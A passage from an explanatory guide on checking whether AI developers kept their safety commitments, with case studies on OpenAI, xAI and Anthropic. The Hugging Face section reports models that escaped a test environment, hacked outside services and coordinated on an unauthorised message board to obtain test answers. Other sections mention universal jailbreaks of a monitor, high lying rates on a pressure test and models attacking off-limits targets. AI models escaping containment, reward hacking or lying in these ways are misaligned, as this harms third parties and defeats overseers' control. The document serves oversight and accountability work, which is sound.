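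Neither law protects an employee for giving confidential information to a journalist, so staff who break a confidentiality agreement can face dismissal or a lawsuit. Some companies have also restricted criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take the shares away and released former staff from the agreements.

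Current staff who share information take a real risk, whatever their motives. In early October 2026, Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. That doesn't establish whether they were whistleblowers. An outsider who talks to current staff should suggest they see a lawyer first, ask what they saw and how they know, and never encourage them to copy files.

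#### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew in detail how OpenAI presents its risks to the public. His essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", mixes testimony with opinion, and an investigator needs to separate the two.

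Robinson's clearest testimony is about his colleagues. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, he writes that "as far as I know" he never encountered one with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. This evidence is first-hand but limited, because he can't have known everyone's background, and OpenAI could rebut much of it by naming colleagues with that experience. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he also describes a sprint from launch to launch that leaves too little room for care. He experienced the pace himself, but it is his judgement that it leaves too little room for care.

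The rest of Robinson's account is mostly conclusion rather than observation. He argues that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding the problems and then strengthening safeguards makes failures inevitable, and that AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as writing, "The time for trial and error is over." His years at the company make the argument worth hearing, but his evidence is the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's later disclosures, which outsiders can assess as well as he can.

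OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening security in its testing environments and improving its monitoring. Colleagues disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". His support is useful because he had little to gain by giving it. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended the practice of learning from releases as "a massive success". Robinson has acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but says he alone decided to speak. Readers should know about the firm, though it doesn't affect whether he is right.

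None of these statements is an allegation that OpenAI broke a particular promise. Robinson may know things that would help to show that it did, such as whether managers removed test results from a draft safety report, or whether OpenAI released a model before its tests were complete. An investigator would learn more by asking him about those things than about the company's culture. SB 53 would protect him much better if he gave confidential details to the Attorney General than if he gave them to a magazine.

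### Independent verification so far

Resignations are a poor substitute for regular inspection. According to Gallagher's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their safety frameworks were still limited.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for auditing AI companies. AVERI does not aim to become an auditor itself. It has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest grade resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow, and the highest would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. With such a scale, a company that called a few days of testing an "independent audit" could expect to be asked which grade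 it met.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators in the company, whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could check many of the promises that leave no public trace. They could see whether OpenAI wrote down why it considered a model's risk acceptable, how a company uses its models internally, or which day a test finished.

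The pledges' usefulness depends on their terms. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported on 27 September that the two companies were selecting the outside evaluators and developing their own audit systems, and that critics thought the companies were influencing who would oversee them. Embedded evaluators chosen this way would have the same weakness as any auditor a company hires.

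Both companies have since made further promises, but none of these shows that an embedded evaluator has started work. Two days after that report, they signed the White House accord, and they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. In October OpenAI said it was expanding its work with third-party evaluators, and Anthropic repeated its pledge in its prospectus. Better evidence would be a named evaluator, a published description of what that evaluator is allowed to see, and a first report that the company had no power to edit.

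## Deciding whether a commitment was broken

Until embedded evaluators start to publish, outsiders have to judge AI companies on incomplete evidence. Two careful people can reach opposite conclusions about the same release, often because one is arguing about what the company did and the other about what its promise meant. It helps to take the questions in a fixed order.

### The test

1. Did the rule apply? The document must have been in force at the time, and it must have covered this model and this use of it.
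2. Was the trigger met?
3. Did the company take the promised action, on time and to the promised standard?
4. Does an exception hold? It counts only if the company wrote it down before it acted.
5. What is the best innocent reading? The critic looks for the account most favourable to the company that still fits the text and the known facts.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the company did not break the rule and the critic can stop. For Larch's silence about the server, the answer to the first question is no, because no promise or statute covered accidents during testing.

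The case that Larch broke its promise to its testers is much stronger. The promise covered every new model, and the chief executive had mentioned no exceptions. Larch then released a new model after giving the testers four days with it instead of two weeks. The last question still matters, because if Larch had given the testers a nearly finished version ten days earlier, it could say they had two weeks in all. A critic should look for a record of earlier access, and ask Larch about it, before calling the four days a breach.

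Each duty then gets one of five results.

| Result | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised |
| Breach | A clear rule applied, its trigger was met, the company did not act, and no exception or reasonable innocent reading excuses it |
| Disputed reading | People mostly agree on the facts, but the text has more than one reasonable meaning and the answer depends on which is right |
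| Missing disclosure | The company should have published something, and a proper search does not find it |
| Cannot be known | The facts that would decide the case are inside the company |

An observer who calls something a disputed reading should still say which reading is better and why. A missing disclosure may itself break a duty to publish. One release can have several results, because the company may keep one duty and break another. These results are the observer's own conclusions, and only a court can settle whether a company broke the law.

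### GPT-5.3-Codex: did a High rating require misalignment safeguards?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, says this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that this rating requires.

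The Preparedness Framework attaches four duties to a High rating in cybersecurity, and the accusation concerns only one of them. Another duty is to protect against misuse by customers. To meet it, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and made heavy users of risky functions prove their identity. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the conversation monitor still found six universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a safeguard on every request tried. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI published these results and judged that the remaining risk was low enough. It also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, as Fortune (2026) reported.

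| Duty at High | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse, before external release | Several layers, tested by outsiders, with known weaknesses | Kept, if OpenAI was right that they were sufficient |
| Contributions to cyber defence | Credits for defenders and free security tools for some open-source projects | Kept |
| Security controls | OpenAI's general description of them | Cannot be known |
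| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | See below | Disputed reading |

#### The disputed duty

Misalignment safeguards protect against a model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI requires them for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, so the duty depends on how OpenAI's staff use the model, not on its public release.

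The trigger was probably met. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but couldn't rule it out after the model passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI gave up the possible argument that a precautionary rating triggers nothing when it wrote that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards". It did not publish how widely its staff used the model, though it described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering internal use of Codex, its coding tool.

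By its own account, OpenAI had not fully taken the action either. Its monitoring checked the model's work only after it was done, and OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards were not required. It wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

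The phrase does appear in the framework's column on the risks of a High rating. OpenAI warns there that a model with both abilities might get past its controls and so undermine the company's management of every other risk. Misalignment safeguards are an obvious answer to that danger, and a model without long-range autonomy might not need them.

But the requirements column contains no such condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy already requires a misalignment safeguards report on any model rated High in a tracked category. If the cyber duty also depended on autonomy, it would add almost nothing to that entry.

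The framework's appendix is the biggest problem for OpenAI's reading, which is that the requirement for safeguards against a misaligned model never arises if the model has low autonomy. The appendix lists test results that show the model can't act autonomously as one way of demonstrating that these safeguards are good enough. Low autonomy is therefore a way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI has to supply the evidence.

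Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same view, according to Gallagher. All three were interpreting the framework after the argument had started. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more useful evidence because it dates from April 2025, when nobody had a stake in the answer. It said that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That supports the critics' reading, but the "probably" also supports OpenAI's claim that the text was not entirely clear.

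#### If OpenAI's reading is right

On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for the ability.

The outside evidence is mixed. The security company Irregular gave the model a set of realistic multi-stage attacks to carry out, and it completed none of them. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making new findings after tens of hours on a problem. The Midas Project also said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing long tasks on its own.

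OpenAI was also much more cautious about automated cyberattacks than about long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. But it relied on the absence of evidence for long-range autonomy, even though that ability, as the framework defines it, overlaps heavily with automating cyberattacks.

The meaning of the sentence is disputed, and the critics' reading is clearly the better one. If OpenAI's reading is correct, no one can know whether it kept the duty without a reliable test of autonomy. OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence and could have corrected it at any time in the previous ten months, but it explained what it had meant only on the day it released the first model the sentence affected. The public can reasonably expect a company to settle what its safety rules mean before it needs them, so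 OpenAI's failure to do so is a gap even if it didn't breach the duty.

OpenAI's legal position in February is uncertain. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law. OpenAI did not publish its Governance Framework until May. If the Preparedness Framework was not its frontier AI framework before then, OpenAI needed another document to comply with the statute.

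### Grok Code Fast 1: a number and an unwritten exception

xAI's safety framework of August 2025 contained a rule that was unusually easy to check. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie and counts how often it does. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a reported score of 71.9 per cent.

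xAI released the model even though its score was almost 22 points over the limit, so the trigger and the action need little discussion. xAI responded that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

The strongest argument for xAI is that MASK measures lying in conversation, whereas people use a coding model to write and repair software. The score might be a poor guide to how the model behaves in that work, and blocking a harmless tool because of an irrelevant test doesn't make anyone safer.

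That would have been a good reason to write an exception for coding models. xAI presumably knew it was about to release one when it published the framework only a week earlier, yet Gallagher mentions no such exception in it. The limit's purpose doesn't help xAI much either. It was meant to reduce the risk of loss of control, which Gallagher argues is greater when a model acts on a computer than when it only talks. If a coding model falsely reports that its program passed every test, the user may install the program without checking it, which can do real damage.

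If the August text contained no exception for coding models, xAI broke a clear voluntary promise. It did not violate SB 53, which was not yet in force. This account of the rule and of xAI's answer comes from a group that campaigns on such cases, so anyone who repeats the accusation should check xAI's own text.

xAI's later conduct looks better on this point. Gallagher reports that its Grok 4.1 Thinking had "an honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. She presumably means dishonesty, because the limit is on lying. On that reading xAI kept its rule, though with only one point to spare it would be useful to know how many times it ran the test.

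The 50 per cent limit may have been a poor measure of danger, but it let people decide quickly whether the commitment was broken. People have argued for months about whether OpenAI broke its much longer framework, and they still haven't agreed.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out of the test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face and four accounts at other online services. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had been trying to get the answers to the test.

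An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model was a prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to the public, also took part.

METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. It reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI chose for the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

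CyberScoop reported that OpenAI found the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

#### Did the July models meet the threshold?

Critical is the higher of the two levels in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

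- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that are strong enough for that level.

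In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), several experts argue that the models had reached Critical. Calvin thought the prototype appeared to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported that view, but he also pointed out the main difficulty with the first condition. The models exploited some unknown flaws, but that doesn't show that they could do so at every level of severity, and one incident doesn't show that they could do it in "many" critical systems.

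The second condition fits much better. No person directed the attack at any stage. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and wrote that it showed advanced models can find "novel attack paths in real-world systems". Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, though OpenAI had asked them to attempt difficult exploits within the test.

OpenAI could reply that the targets were not well defended. Its own environment had weaknesses that it has since repaired, and there is little public evidence of how strong Hugging Face's defences were. OpenAI could also argue that the threshold describes what one model can do, whereas more than a thousand agents spent days on this attack. The second argument is weaker, because an attacker could also run many copies of a model, and OpenAI promises in the framework to test models at their highest settings and with the best available supporting software.

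When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September it rated another model, Astra, as Critical and called it the first to reach that level, so it had not given the prototype that rating. But Astra played no part in the incident, and its rating doesn't explain why the prototype wasn't rated Critical.

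People dispute whether the prototype was Critical, and the second condition gives the critics the better argument. In February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. By the same standard, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out Critical for a model that had just broken into another company. But OpenAI had never promised to be that cautious every time.

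The answer may make little practical difference for the prototype. By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which is about as complete a halt as the framework could require. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because it stayed on the market. The investigators' public findings don't establish how much of the attack it could have carried out without the prototype.

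#### What the pause satisfied

OpenAI's other measures concerned its current and future models, mainly Astra. The dates come from OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September and from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

- After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
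- On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and let other work continue.
- On 18 August many Astra projects were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind.
- On 28 August it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release.

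Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run, citing OpenAI.

Two rules in the Preparedness Framework are relevant to these events. The milder one requires extra safeguards during the development of models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI added isolation, monitoring and limits on network access once it thought Astra might be Critical, so by its own account it followed this rule.

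The promise to halt is the stricter rule. It requires a halt to last until the standards exist, so the two-week pause alone could not satisfy it. OpenAI paused only some kinds of training, and did so to make its research systems more secure after the hack.

If the duty to halt began with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI could say that it had already met the condition for continuing, because by then it had spent weeks writing and applying stronger requirements. If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI kept its promise only if it had already specified adequate standards for the part of Astra's development that it did not halt.

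The framework's wording favours the later date, because the duty to halt applies when a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI was still unsure whether the model had. The earlier date is closer to the rule's purpose. OpenAI took 25 days to decide, and a developer that can keep training while it decides whether a model is Critical has a reason to decide slowly.

Whichever date is right, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because they can't tell whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. The April 2025 framework sets out controls for High only. OpenAI's posts describe stronger measures, such as giving staff 30 minutes to show that an urgent alert is a false alarm before they pause the activity. But the posts contain no general standard for Critical that others could use to check those measures.

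OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached Critical, OpenAI was still only planning the update. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had said only that it "expected" to make the update in time, but it was late in addressing a problem it had foreseen.

#### The February argument in July

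The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. OpenAI had argued that the rule required misalignment safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, and agents running on it and the prototype had worked for days without direction. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now", which is a fair question on OpenAI's own reading of the rule.

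OpenAI could argue that the duty covers large-scale internal deployment and that a test may not count as deployment. The framework also accepts an isolated environment as a safeguard, and OpenAI had one. The environment failed, but a promise to have a safeguard does not guarantee that it will always work. However, OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and the July test showed that it had misjudged the risk.

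To decide the matter, we would need to know whether OpenAI had a misalignment safeguards report for GPT-5.6 Sol before July, and what that report claimed. Until OpenAI or an investigator produces the report, the result is "cannot be known". This accusation deserves more attention than it has received, because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of Critical.

OpenAI kept several promises after the incident. In July it said it would publish a technical report, and it did on 26 August. It let in outside investigators, who published their own findings. The day after concluding that Astra might be Critical, it told the public, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) also claims that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That may be true, but the evidence is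 OpenAI's own testing, done afterwards.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: did OpenAI have to publish risk tiers?

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The accusation concerns the risk tiers in the Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers and had no sections matching the framework's four categories of risk. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks.

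OpenAI had published the Governance Framework in May, so it applied to all three releases. OpenAI uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and ties no particular safeguard to any of them. This is a weaker commitment than the one Forlini describes, which is to give each new model a tier in every category and take particular measures at each tier. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it can't have broken a promise by failing to publish a tier there.

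For cyberattacks and biological weapons, OpenAI has published much of the missing information as ratings under its Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework defines tiers 2 and 3 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for High and Critical. A reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity can therefore work out that it belongs in tier 3. OpenAI also kept its separate promise to publish its Preparedness Framework findings with each of these releases.

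The Preparedness Framework has no rating for loss of control. Its nearest category, AI self-improvement, covers only part of the danger, because a model could be poor at AI research and still be good at evading its monitors.

#### Where the duty comes from

Neither document clearly requires OpenAI to publish a tier on its own. The Governance Framework promises only "details" of the risk assessments, and SB 53 requires a summary of them but doesn't oblige a developer to use tiers.

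OpenAI's Governance Framework and SB 53 together make the case stronger. In the framework, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. SB 53 makes the framework binding and includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore had to publish a summary of whatever assessment it made, even if it found tiers impracticable. If it did assign a tier, the summary should probably include it.

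OpenAI may have assessed loss of control and published the results outside the section where critics looked. Two days before releasing Astra, it reported a test in which models could attack off-limits targets instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the runs, and Astra never did. The test is relevant to loss of control, so it would be wrong to claim that OpenAI published nothing on the subject before Astra's release. But OpenAI did not present the test as an assessment under the Governance Framework, and a result from one kind of test is not an estimate of the overall risk.

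The developer may instead have made an assessment and kept the results private, which would be hard to reconcile with SB 53's duty to summarise them. If it made no assessment, it failed to do what its framework says it will do.

For now, the finding is that a disclosure about loss of control is missing and that, for the other categories, OpenAI mostly failed to use the labels it had chosen. The absence of tiers doesn't by itself prove the three violations that the Midas Project alleges. OpenAI could answer the more serious part of the accusation by pointing to the page where it summarised its assessment of loss of control by the day of release, for each of the three releases. If there is no such page, the missing disclosure is probably a breach.

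## When a company changes its commitment

In the cases so far, the rule stayed the same, but a company can also rewrite it. If Larch changes "two weeks" to "a reasonable period" the day before it gives its testers four days, it has arguably kept its promise as now worded, and a critic who checks only for a breach will find nothing wrong. The critic also has to compare the old and new wording and judge the change itself.

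### Comparing two versions

The comparison should start from the old text, because people who start from the new version or the company's announcement tend to miss what was removed. For each promise in the old text, the observer looks for a matching one in the new text and marks the promise as kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or dropped. The observer then checks the new text for additions.

Software that highlights differences between versions works well for small edits but can mislead when a company reorganises a document. A side-by-side copy shows the August and November versions of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for an imaginary developer. METR moved the section on timing from the end of the first chapter to the beginning, which a program could easily show as a deletion and an unrelated addition. The November version also labels the passages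 that come from the EU's Code of Practice and from SB 53. Such labels would be useful on a real framework, because a company may drop a sentence it wrote voluntarily but not one that the law requires.

The observer then asks five questions about each important change:

1. Was the trigger already near when the company changed the rule?
2. Did the company announce the change and say plainly what it had removed?
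3. Did the change weaken the duty or strengthen it?
4. What reason did the company give, and does the evidence support it?
5. Does an earlier promise to someone else still stand?

The first question matters because a company that changes a rule early doesn't yet know exactly what it would lose by following it. On the second, SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their legal frameworks, but no statute sets a deadline for disclosing changes to a purely voluntary policy. The fifth is easy to forget. A company can amend its own policy whenever it likes, but doing so doesn't release it from a promise it made to a government.

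### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy it had followed, in several versions, since 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The detailed rules covered ASL-3, the set of safeguards Anthropic requires for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. If Anthropic couldn't protect a model it had already released, it would withdraw it.

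Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard by the time of the rewrite, so the argument is about the next level, ASL-4, which Anthropic had never fully defined. Its general commitment implied a promise to pause at that level, but no detailed rule stated it.

A footnote in the old policy also contained an escape clause. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones passed a threshold, or was about to, and so endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports that the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency" in 2023 and that Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version.

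#### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the main promises.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a dangerous model | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures | Weaker |
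| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry | Weaker |
| A written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Required once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises to report on the risk | Weaker |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever rivals do | Kept |
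| Public reports | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too | Stronger |
| Outside review of risk assessments | Anthropic asks experts for input | A full public review, but only in narrow circumstances | Stronger |
| Telling the US government that a model needs more than basic safeguards | Promised | No counterpart | Dropped |
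| Emergency exercises, including for a pause in training | Promised | No counterpart | Dropped |

Williams and Freund don't mention the last two rows in their comparison. Both are minor compared with the pause. Anthropic may still do both things, but it no longer promises them in this policy.

The new conditions for delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make that argument for its own model, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

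Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is arguably also when the public would most want somebody to be careful. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. A third promise, to match a rival's better safeguard when that would be no more expensive, requires "a significant effort" but no delay.

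As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic has reversed its approach. It used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals raise theirs, or if Anthropic is well ahead.

The non-binding goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap are meant to keep up the internal pressure that the old deadlines created. Anthropic promises to keep old roadmaps online and to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it can't reach it. By 2 April 2026 it had met two of the goals. One was to launch research projects on ambitious new kinds of security, which is much easier than finishing them. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

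#### Was the trigger near?

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out that ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that ability as a threshold.

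This was less serious than it looks. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misaligned models, but not a pause. Anthropic had also begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which covered some of the same issues.

The thresholds with more demanding requirements were further off. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the original idea, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Anthropic therefore changed the rule before it had to comply, when it could already see roughly what compliance would require.

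#### Did Anthropic say what it had removed?

Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, with a long explanation. In it, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a restructuring that separates the company's plans from its recommendations, and never mentions a pause. Readers learned more from Karnofsky, who wrote the same day, in a personal capacity, that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". Williams and Freund quote him as saying that the biggest change in the new version is the retreat from implied promises to pause.

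Anthropic's log includes a marked-up comparison for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. The changelog inside the policy calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and links to an essay explaining it. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to record "any differences" in a change log. The essay leaves out several of them, so linking to it falls short of that promise in a small way that anyone can verify.

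#### The reasons

Anthropic gave a combination of three reasons for the change. First, it had found that tests could neither show that a model was safe nor prove that it was dangerous, so it had not persuaded anyone else to act when a model reached a threshold. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the highest protections alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

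Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, emphasised competition. Gallagher reports that Kaplan told TIME the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky stressed the design of the rule. He had been pushing for the change for about a year and didn't consider the lack of regulation a recent discovery.

His most important argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he writes that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding a capability means an expensive pause, a company has a strong motive not to find it. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

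The pressure he describes is real, and critics of the industry had been warning about it for years. It arose because the old policy required a costly pause if a model crossed the line, and Anthropic judged its own models. Anthropic removed most of the pause requirement but still judges its own models. It could have kept the requirement and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky would presumably reply that a pause by Anthropic alone would still be a mistake, whoever ordered it, but that is a separate argument that depends on what rivals would do in the meantime.

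Anthropic's case has a gap here. The escape clause already covered a rival moving ahead without safeguards, but Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic didn't claim to have met the clause's conditions. It changed the policy under its general power to make amendments, which wasn't subject to those conditions.

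#### What the promise was worth

Critics mainly answer that a promise a company can drop when it becomes burdensome never gave anyone assurance. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader there asked where he had called the policy empty beforehand. Hermle and Leicht's prediction is stronger evidence because it is dated.

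In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says people chose careers based on it. A defender of the change asks who promised what to whom, and says they have seen few specifics. Karnofsky himself accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

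His defence is that the policy was meant to work by making safety urgent inside the company, not by being unbreakable, and that it succeeded. He credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He is probably right, and that is a considerable achievement, but it doesn't show whether outsiders can rely on the policy. A deadline that staff take seriously can improve a company's conduct even if management is free to move it, but an outsider who relies on the deadline needs to know that management won't move it.

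Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow, and they value the Risk Reports, which also explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. They object to keeping the promise and relying on the escape clause, because Anthropic would then have a motive to argue that its own models added little to the world's risk. That objection also applies to the new policy, because Anthropic may still justify going ahead by comparing itself with rivals. If the comparison plays a major part, however, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that helps oversee the company, must approve.

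#### The promise made in Seoul

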